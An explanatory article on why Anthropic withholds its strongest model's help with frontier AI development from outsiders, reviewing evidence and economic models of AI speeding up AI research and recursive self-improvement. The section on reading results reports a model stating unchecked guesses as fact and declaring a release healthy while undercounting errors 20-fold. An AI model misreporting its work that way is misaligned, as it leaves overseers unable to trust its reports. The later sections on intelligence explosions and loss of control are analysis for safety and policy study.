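# Restricting access to AI that speeds up AI research: the reasons and the evidence

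## What is being restricted, and from whom

In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of the strongest model it had trained, but withheld the model's help with building frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability. When a user asks for such help, a weaker model answers. Anthropic explains in its *System Card* (2026), a technical document released with the model, that it worries about speeding up AI development in general and about helping developers whose safeguards may be poorer than its own.

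Claude is a large language model made by Anthropic. Such models learn from large amounts of text, then are trained further to follow instructions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Frontier developers, the companies that train the strongest models, now use them to build the next ones. Anthropic lets its own researchers use the full model for this work and gives everyone else a somewhat limited version.

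Whether restricting access is reasonable depends on three questions that people often treat as one. Is AI speeding up AI research? Does outside access add to any danger the speed-up brings? Does a restriction reduce that danger without unacceptable downsides? AI could be speeding up research a great deal even if outside access adds little to the danger, or if a restriction mostly hinders people who pose no danger.

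### The parts of AI research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the company uses its own models, divides the work on a frontier model into engineering and research. Engineering means writing the code, setting up the computers and overseeing the training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. Current models are much better at some of these steps than at others.

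AI models contribute most to AI research through coding. A frontier model trains on thousands of chips, so its developer needs software that prepares the training text, splits the calculation between the chips and handles chip failures. As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. Claude also fixes faults. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the machines and very little explanation. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option responsible. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two to three days of work.

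A kernel is a small, specialised program that carries out one basic operation on a chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Faster kernels allow more training on the same hardware. On Anthropic's hardest kernel task, the best speed-up by Claude Mythos 5 (the same model as Fable 5, with some safeguards lifted) was 431 times. Anthropic estimates that a person would need about 40 hours to reach 300 times. None of the five automated research tasks for which Anthropic reported scores involves chip design, so the scores don't show how much the model would help with that.

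Current models are also good at running experiments towards a fixed goal. Anthropic tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small language model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, sped the code up about four times when Anthropic re-ran the test in June 2026, and Mythos 5 averaged about 70 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

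The evidence on whether AI can design experiments is mixed. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% of the gap between a poor supervisor and an ideal one. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a study with a much worse outcome. In that study, AI agents were given research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and the human researchers graded the results. The agents could build the experimental apparatus, but they could not settle on hypotheses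 worth testing or decide what evidence would answer the question, and they carried on when an approach had plainly failed. The most likely explanation for the difference is that Anthropic's agents had a score to improve and the agents working on the NeurIPS questions did not.

Models seem weakest at coming up with new ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked models to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper by human researchers, which the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The result is early and rests on a single technique, but it agrees with the NeurIPS study.

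Reading results comes somewhere in between. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. Because the researcher had taken a wrong turn in every case, the figures are better evidence of improvement over time than of who has better judgement. Among 886 everyday uses of a nearly finished Mythos 5 inside the company, Anthropic counted 41 in which the model stated an unchecked guess as fact. In one, it declared a software release healthy after checking for a single kind of error, and later undercounted the errors by a factor of 20.

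Anthropic sums up the pattern as acceleration in "engineering execution rather than research judgment". Its examples of blocked work are all engineering: pipelines for the first and largest stage of training, infrastructure for training across many machines, and the design of AI chips. An outsider who wants to discuss a new idea loses little by comparison, because present evidence suggests that models have least to offer there. This may soon change. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for the testing organisation METR, adds that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

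### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that some companies use the term for any contribution AI makes to improving models, while others reserve it for AI that does the whole job by itself.

AI self-improvement in the weak sense has been going on for years. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told reporters that people already use each generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. In the strong sense, an AI system designs and trains its successor with little or no human work, the successor does the same, and so on. Anthropic says that it has not reached this point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

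*Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) defines the strong sense of automation with a thought experiment. AI research would count as fully automated if the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on the relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. Cotra concedes that the number is arbitrary. A much earlier milestone, which Cotra calls adequacy, would come when AI systems could make any progress at all without human technical staff.

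Most of what is happening now falls between these senses. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that laboratories publish several measures, including the share of their AI research done by AI. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, sorted them into a tree of 542 task types, and graded each on Epoch AI's scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August Claude was leading about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. Leading meant that it could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously. A Claude model did the grading, which is a reason for some caution about the exact figure.

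The idea goes back to Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell us how to keep it under control. People often omit this condition when they quote the sentence, but Gizmodo includes it.

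Good's argument starts from a machine that already outperforms everyone at everything. It doesn't cover machines that write excellent code but have mediocre ideas, and it assumes that successive improvements won't get so much harder that the process stalls. Salvaggio also objects to the word "self" in "self-improvement". A model improves only where an automatic signal, such as a test that a program passes or fails, can replace human judgement, and many copies of one model working together tend to converge on the same few ideas.

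Anthropic's reason for the restriction requires only that models give other developers useful help, as they already do. When the company introduced the restriction, it judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its own capability threshold for automated AI research, the level at which its safety framework calls for extra precautions. A model would cross that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or speed up AI progress dramatically, which Anthropic takes to mean a sustained doubling of the pace. By November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put recent progress at the company at about twice the earlier rate, with substantial uncertainty.

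### The ladder of access

A developer can give outsiders more or less of a model, and the options form a rough ladder.

At the lowest level of access, only the developer uses the model. Anthropic's staff worked with Mythos 5 extensively before its release. Outsiders at this stage learn what the company chooses to publish, which may be little. Even after METR's assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, describing it as confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers.

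Vetted access gives fuller use of a model to people whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. Anthropic released Mythos 5 first to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software, and planned similar access for biologists. Partners can use abilities that Anthropic withholds from the public version, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. But they don't receive the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so Anthropic can still monitor their use and end their access.

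Fable 5 is available to the public with some uses blocked. It has the same weights as Mythos 5 and differs in its classifiers, which are separate models that detect requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier model development, or distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request goes to the latest model in the less capable Opus line, and the user sees a notice. On flagged requests, outsiders therefore lose the difference in capability between the two models. That difference was roughly a factor of two on the small training test, where Opus 4.8, the substitute at the time of release, averaged a 33-fold speed-up and Mythos 5 averaged 70-fold.

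Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* calls this a new development for modern language models, because safety features were now changing access to frontier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes the same pairing of a public version and a less restricted one.

Open weights give outsiders the most access. Anyone with enough computing power can download the model, run it, train it further and strip out its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. Outsiders can use it for every kind of AI research, including study of the model's internal workings. However, the best open models are less capable than the best closed ones. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that the strongest open-weight model matches the top closed models of six to seven months earlier on cybersecurity.

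### How this differs from weapons and hacking

Anthropic uses much the same systems to block help with AI research as it does for weapons and hacking, but the cases are quite different.

The concern with weapons is a person who means to do harm. A model reaches Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. Doing so is a crime, and the victims are easy to picture. Hacking is less clear-cut because defenders search for the same flaws as attackers, but breaking into someone else's system is still illegal and can cause damage within hours.

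By contrast, many lawful companies routinely write training pipelines. Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers to develop competing models with Claude, but a customer who does so has broken a contract, not attacked anyone. The harm that concerns Anthropic would follow only after several more steps: another developer trains a powerful model sooner than it otherwise could, the model poses risks like those of Anthropic's own models, the developer has not taken comparable precautions, and eventually someone misuses the model or loses control of it. Each step depends on choices that other people have yet to make, and some of those developers may be as careful as Anthropic. Anthropic also worries about the overall pace of AI development, a concern that would apply even if every developer were careful. It says it remains uncertain how severe these risks are.

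Vetting is also harder to apply to AI research than to biology. A biologist can show that she works on vaccines, which settles most of what a developer needs to know. An engineer at a rival laboratory can be just as honest about wanting to train a better model, but that model is what worries Anthropic.

Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, so the outsiders best placed to use this kind of help are Anthropic's competitors. A company loses very little business by refusing to explain nerve agents, but it may gain a good deal by refusing to help rivals build their products. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell from the block alone how much that gain mattered, because the commercial benefit would be the same even if the safety reason were entirely sincere. Anthropic's own wording is consistent with both motives. In a heading in the June system card, it calls the first version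 of the measure "our competitive use safeguards". *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original text at length. That text begins with the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development, and its next sentence turns to the ban on building competing models.

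## How faster AI research could feed on itself

Whatever Anthropic's motives, its worry about the pace of AI development is more justified if recursive self-improvement is a strong feedback loop. The strength of the loop depends on how much faster a whole laboratory moves when AI makes its researchers more productive, and on how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Economists have studied both questions in other industries for decades, and several groups have now applied the same methods to AI.

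### Why a laboratory speeds up less than its researchers

AI research uses labour and computing power. Labour is the thinking, coding and planning, whether people or AI systems do it. Computing power, or compute, is what the experiments run on. A production function is a formula that turns amounts of each input into an amount of output. The most common kind, called Cobb-Douglas, raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. For AI research it might look like this, with ^ meaning "to the power of":

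research output = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If labour rises by 1%, output rises by about 0.55%. These powers are a rough judgement by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, uses them to relate two quantities that people often confuse. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises one researcher's effective output. An uplift of 3.5 is as useful as having every researcher do everything 3.5 times as fast. AI research acceleration is the factor by which AI raises the speed of progress, compared with the same people and computers without it.

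If uplift is 3.5 and compute stays the same, output rises by a factor of 3.5^0.55, or about 2. Researchers think up and code experiments 3.5 times as fast, but the laboratory only doubles its speed because it has no more chips to run them on. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, starts from an uplift of 1.6 and arrives at an acceleration of about 1.2. That implies an exponent of about 0.4 on labour, so people who use this kind of formula disagree on the numbers to put in it.

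Cobb-Douglas also assumes that extra labour can always make up for scarce compute to some degree. It may not. Cooks and ovens are a familiar case: a bakery with one oven soon stops gaining from extra cooks. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 for Cobb-Douglas, higher if one input easily replaces the other, and lower if each is of little use without the other. With an elasticity of 0.4 and equal weights, the production function becomes:

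research output = (0.5 × labour^−1.5 + 0.5 × compute^−1.5)^(−2/3)

Suppose labour and compute both start at 1, which makes output 1. If labour rises to 3.5 while compute stays at 1, labour^−1.5 falls to about 0.15, the sum in the brackets falls to about 0.58, and output rises to about 1.44. If labour keeps rising without limit, its term approaches zero, the sum approaches the 0.5 from compute, and output levels off at about 1.59. Under this formula, even infinitely productive researchers could not double the laboratory's speed, so it could not reach Anthropic's threshold of a sustained doubling due to AI.

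In practice, laboratories keep buying chips. Kwa estimates that compute triples each year, which by itself raises research input about 1.6 times a year under Greenblatt's formula. If compute grew eightfold in two years while uplift reached 3.5, research would move about five times as fast, but AI assistance would account for only a doubling. A safety threshold based only on the part due to AI can therefore miss much of the speedup.

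### From lines of code to researcher uplift

Nobody can observe researcher uplift directly. In July 2026, Kwa tried to estimate it in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, using Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. The estimate uses a production function for a single researcher, with code and all other work as the two inputs. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI hasn't helped with the rest of their work, uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

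The answer hardly depends on how well code substitutes for other work. If the two substitute poorly, with an elasticity of 0.5, researchers would have moved most of their time to the other work, leaving about 17% for coding. For them to still produce eight times as much code, AI must have made coding about 23 times as fast. The time they freed gives an uplift of 2.75. With an elasticity of 2, they would spend 83% of their time coding, the coding speed-up would be only 4.8, and uplift would be 2.91. The two effects cancel almost exactly because eight is close to the square of the mathematical constant e, about 7.4.

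Kwa then adjusts for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, which lowers the estimated uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. Kwa's overall central estimate is about 2.5, which corresponds to an acceleration of about 1.65 under Greenblatt's formula.

The calculation is weakest in assuming that eight times as much code means eight times as much useful code. In an earlier METR experiment, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has become longer for the same work by the middle of that range, its real output has risen about 4.4 times and uplift is close to 2. Researchers also now use AI to write things they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page for monitoring long-running AI agents and a complete redo of a project's statistics for one check. The calculation also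 assumes that people divide their time to get the most research done, but some may write more code because it has become fun.

Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, thinks these problems are large enough to defeat the argument. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic is producing only about 2.5 times as much real code. Kwa's basic formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6 and an acceleration of about 1.3. The uplift also depends on the share of time that went on coding. Kwa uses a half because that is roughly the median of what people find reasonable when asked. If the true share was below a third, the uplift from code alone would be below 2, since 8^(1/3) is 2.

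Some errors could instead make the estimate too low. If AI also makes the rest of the work 1.3 times as fast, uplift rises from 2.8 to 3.2. METR later found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, which would correspond to an uplift of about 3.5 if AI assistance explains all of the increase.

### When each improvement speeds up the next

If AI doubles the pace of research, the pace could then stay at that level. It will keep rising without more chips or people only if each improvement speeds up the search for the next by more than that search gets harder.

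Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, express this balance as a number, r. The number r is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. They imagine that AI systems can already do all AI research and that the number of chips is fixed. Software then improves through better algorithms, training methods and data. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort doubles. Improvements that make each AI researcher more capable are counted by how much research they add.

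Take r = 1.2 and suppose that researchers have done 100 units of work so far.

1. One doubling of efficiency takes 1/1.2, or 0.83, doublings of total effort. Total effort must therefore grow by a factor of 2^0.83, about 1.78, which means going from 100 units to 178. That is 78 units of new work.
2. The next doubling takes the total from 178 to about 317, or 139 units of new work. This is 1.78 times as much as before, because the easier ideas have gone.
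3. But efficiency has doubled, so twice as many AI researchers share the work. The time needed is 1.78/2, or 0.89, of the time for the previous doubling. Each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last.

With r = 0.8, total effort must grow by a factor of 2^1.25, about 2.38, for each doubling. The workforce only doubles, so each doubling takes 2.38/2, or about 1.19, times as long as the last. In general, the ratio of each doubling time to the previous one is 2^(1/r − 1), so doublings get faster whenever r is above 1. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential.

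If r stayed above 1 forever, progress would become infinite in a finite time. For example, if the first doubling took a month and r stayed at 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about nine months. This cannot happen, because a fixed set of chips can only do so much, and r must fall as software approaches that limit. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* extends the model to include the distance to the limit and the losses from many researchers working in parallel. Eth and Davidson see no reason why the limit should lie just above human ability.

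Progress can be fast at first even if r is below 1. With r = 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software therefore improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year, which Eth and Davidson think is roughly comparable to the total rate of AI progress when they wrote, including the growth in hardware. This would happen when AI could already do all of AI research, so even a loop that is slowing down could leave governments and safety researchers little time to respond.

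### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the work, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson collect estimates from several fields, most of them by Epoch AI. The last column applies the formula above to each central estimate.

| Field | Estimate of r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
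| Computer vision | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) | 18% less |
| Reinforcement learning, data needed | 1.6 | 23% less |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 19% more |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 6% less |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 | 39% less |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | about 40% less |

Eth and Davidson rely most on evidence from computer vision. Epoch AI measured how the computing needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard changed between 2012 and 2022, and used the number of published researchers as a measure of effort. The resulting estimates range from a loop that dies out fairly quickly to one that speeds up fast. The figure for algorithms in general is much cruder. It is a typical improvement of 28% a year divided by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

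None of these fields is language models. Eth and Davidson guess that r for current AI is between 1 and 4, after adding improvements that the studies leave out, such as better ways of using a model after training. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical gains came while researchers were getting more chips every year. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and if r is 2, it takes about 30% less time. They put the chance of a self-accelerating loop, with hardware fixed and nobody intervening, at 30% to 60%. That is a judgement about a future in which AI does all the research, so it is weak evidence about how much help from today's models matters.

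### Experiments need chips and time

The cut to r is a guess at how much of past progress was due to hardware. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. They collected 27 yearly observations of staff, wages, compute and chip prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over the period. If laboratories responded by using much more compute per researcher, labour and compute are probably good substitutes.

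By this test the elasticity is about 2.6, so labour could replace compute easily. But Whitfill and Wu also try a version in which research depends on how many experiments a laboratory can run near the size of its largest models. Frontier models have grown so fast that the price of one such experiment has risen faster than wages. In this version the elasticity is −0.1. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

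Whitfill and Wu find that if the elasticity is above 1, software could keep accelerating on fixed hardware under the same condition as before, an r above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, this could happen only if improvements became so much easier to find as software got better that a fixed number of human researchers would already be enough to cause an explosion. They consider this fairly implausible.

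The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for the split between research and training compute, a reported ratio of 1 to 3 at OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect the results, but a changing ratio could make both results wrong, and the result for large experiments badly wrong. An Epoch AI estimate for the same company and year puts about 90% of research and development compute into experiments, nearly the reverse of the reported ratio. The high elasticity also depends on how chip prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu use a different method, it falls from 2.6 to 0.9, just below the dividing line.

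The disagreement is about whether small experiments can substitute for large ones. Better software lets a laboratory run more experiments of a given size on the same chips. But if a useful experiment has to be almost as large as the best current model, and laboratories use their efficiency gains to build more powerful models, the number of useful experiments doesn't grow. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. They also expect AI researchers to waste fewer experiments, by catching bugs beforehand and stopping a run as soon as the answer is clear.

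Some evidence counts against relying on small experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Gundlach and colleagues showing that past improvements in algorithms helped large training runs much more than small ones. If this is true of algorithms in general, better software will eventually be of little use without more chips. The pattern may instead reflect what researchers were looking for, because compute grew every year and they had little reason to search for methods that suit small runs. AI researchers with a fixed number of chips would have a strong reason to search for such methods.

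Training also takes time, however good the researchers are. The first and longest stage can last months, and a new model can't help with research until it exists. Eth and Davidson answer that laboratories could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, the total stays under 20 months however many runs there are. If each takes 75% as long, the total stays under eight months. Models would then improve more slowly, because that part of the gain couldn't also be used to make them more capable. Davidson estimates that retraining would make the path from full automation to strongly superhuman AI up to three times as long. I.J. Good's intelligence explosion could still happen despite that delay, but people would have more time to notice and respond.

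### Work that AI can't yet do

The r model starts when AI can do all of AI research. Until then, people must do some of it, and their part may hold up the rest. Eth and Davidson are optimistic about this stage because if AI handled 95% of the tasks, people could concentrate on the remaining 5%, which would get 20 times as much human effort as before. That works only if people can switch to the remaining tasks and those tasks go faster with more people. Choosing a research direction may not, because 20 people discussing which experiment to run won't necessarily decide 20 times as fast or 20 times as well.

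Cunningham and colleagues show how partial automation can produce a temporary burst of growth. Suppose training a model involves two equally expensive processes, and AI is good at improving only one. Even if AI makes that process free, the total cost only halves. After that, progress depends on the other process, which is no easier to improve than before. Some processes also have a limit on how much they can improve. For example, a kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

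An experiment by METR fits the pattern in which AI is better at engineering than at ideas. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They quickly found easy improvements, but their performance levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while spending on human researchers kept producing gains. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to picking apples, where the agents soon strip the low branches and gain little from searching longer. A more capable model may reach higher branches, so the result shows that running the same model for longer is a poor substitute for using a better one.

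The loop could also speed up progress mainly in abilities that are easy to test automatically, such as coding and much of mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrower acceleration is more likely in the near term than one across all abilities. It would still matter for AI safety, because software security also has good automatic tests.

### Whether the loop is strong enough now

Cunningham and colleagues have also estimated how strong the loop is while people are still part of it. They ask whether AI progress could keep speeding up without any growth in human labour or compute, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. In their simplified model, progress could do this if the product of three numbers is greater than 1.

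The first number is the return to research, which plays the same role as r. They set it at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The second is the effect of better algorithms on a model's abilities, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate this at 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The third is how much one extra point increases a laboratory's research effort. It has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, for the product of the three numbers to exceed 1.

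Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the loop would sustain itself at Anthropic if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 raised research productivity by 15%. Nobody has measured that effect, but the paper makes a rough estimate from a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive, which is a compound gain of about 9% a point over 16 points. The true figure is probably lower, since people tend to overestimate their own gains and research also depends on compute. At 9% a point, doubling the efficiency of software raises research effort by about half, whereas the r model assumes that research effort doubles too.

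On these numbers the loop isn't yet self-sustaining, but that conclusion is sensitive to the estimates used. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency comes from a 2024 estimate that covers only the first stage of training. The paper also cites a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year for all stages. With that figure and the same growth in research inputs, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% a point, so 9% would be enough. But research inputs may have grown faster too, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

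The average since early 2025 may also understate the loop's current strength, because each new point now seems to add more than earlier ones. In a note about the paper published by METR (2026), two of its authors call the calibration "very loose". They add that the evidence for any one bottleneck is not overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The speed of progress alone doesn't show whether the loop has become self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a reproduction number, similar to the one epidemiologists use for disease, which is above 1 when each improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation of models. A laboratory can pass that point before its progress noticeably speeds up, or progress very fast without reaching it because its researchers were more productive to begin with.

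## What tests and productivity studies show

The strength of the loop depends partly on how much AI helps researchers. Public estimates range from a 19% slowdown among software developers in early 2025 to a fourfold gain among Anthropic's researchers in March 2026. Models improved a great deal between those dates, but the methods also differed, since the first figure comes from a timed trial and the second from a staff poll.

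### Anthropic's records

Most of the evidence in *When AI builds itself* comes from Anthropic's own records. Claude's share of the company's code, more than 80%, is measured in lines that engineers merged into production software. In early 2025, before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. The 80% may be too low, because the company's records miss some of Claude's lines and other software generated some of the lines not credited to Claude. But the share of lines doesn't measure Claude's share of the work, because an engineer who tells Claude what to build and then checks the result has done part of the job without writing any code.

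The number of lines of code per engineer at Anthropic hardly changed from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026. By the second quarter of 2026, it was eight times its 2024 level. Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift is based on this figure. Anthropic calls the increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

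In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of an engineer's time, because the company wouldn't have spent that time on them.

Anthropic also tracks how often Claude succeeds at what its staff ask for. On the most open-ended coding tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. These are real tasks, which is an advantage over most benchmarks. But another Claude model grades the sessions, counting each as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. It may miss mistakes that the user missed. The mix of tasks also changes from month to month.

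Anthropic's test of how much models can speed up training code has a cleaner design, because every model starts from the same code. In Anthropic's original results, the average speed-up rose from about 3-fold for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic warns against treating this as a real-world training speed-up, since the gain depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Engineers have already tuned the code used to train frontier models, so it probably has much less room for improvement.

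### METR's tests are running out of hard tasks

METR measures a model by its time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. The length is how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model works on it. The horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, about 90 minutes for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that.

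By then METR's test had too few very long tasks to measure time horizons precisely, and METR had often guessed how long those tasks would take a person instead of timing someone. Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. For Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by a blogger writing as ErnestScribbler, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if METR's human testers were unusually slow or fast.

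Multiplying the horizon by the same factor doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may explain some of the jump between Opus 3 and Sonnet 3.7, but it can't explain the later rise to 12 hours.

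In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's tests with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at judgement than at coding. Timing people on tasks that take weeks is expensive, so METR has to estimate more of the human completion times.

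Outside testers also have little time with each new model. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its release and tested it on five tasks. METR was not paid, and it wrote the first draft of the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit.

Models perform worse on laboratories' everyday work than their time horizons might suggest. In September OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which its *Research acceleration* (2026) describes as AI that does clearly specified research work while people direct it. Some of that work would keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), success rates that OpenAI published two months later show that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training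 runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

The commentator Ramez Naam tried to measure this gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares the task lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time. The lengths predicted from METR's tests were 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those in Google's. Naam converted general benchmark scores into METR task lengths, so errors in that conversion could account for part of the gap. But a large gap is plausible, because METR's tasks mostly come with clear instructions and an automatic score, whereas tasks inside a company often depend on unfamiliar code and unwritten aims.

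### Choosing experiments

Most tests of AI research reward good coding as well as good decisions about what to try. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to separate the two in *TasteVal*. In their test, a model or a human expert designs experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. The eight tasks include choosing training data and fine-tuning a model. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing time on one Nvidia H100 chip.

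The score measures how efficiently the designer uses computing time. If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a certain result and a model needs 20, the model scores 2. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, many from leading AI companies and universities, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3. Its attempts cost an average of $282 each, compared with $9,123 for the experts, including their pay.

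The estimate is imprecise because it is based on only eight tasks, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend. The efficiency of the best models, or how quickly they reach good results, doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. But the quality of the models' final results has kept doubling about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

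The tasks are also easier to score than most frontier research. Each has a quick, reliable measure of progress, and the experiments fit on a single chip. For four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn removed the measure and told the models only roughly what counted as success. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither fall is statistically significant, and the comparison is unfair to the models because the human experts had the measure. Still, the size of the falls is a reason to doubt that a lead over experts on TasteVal would carry over to research without a clear score.

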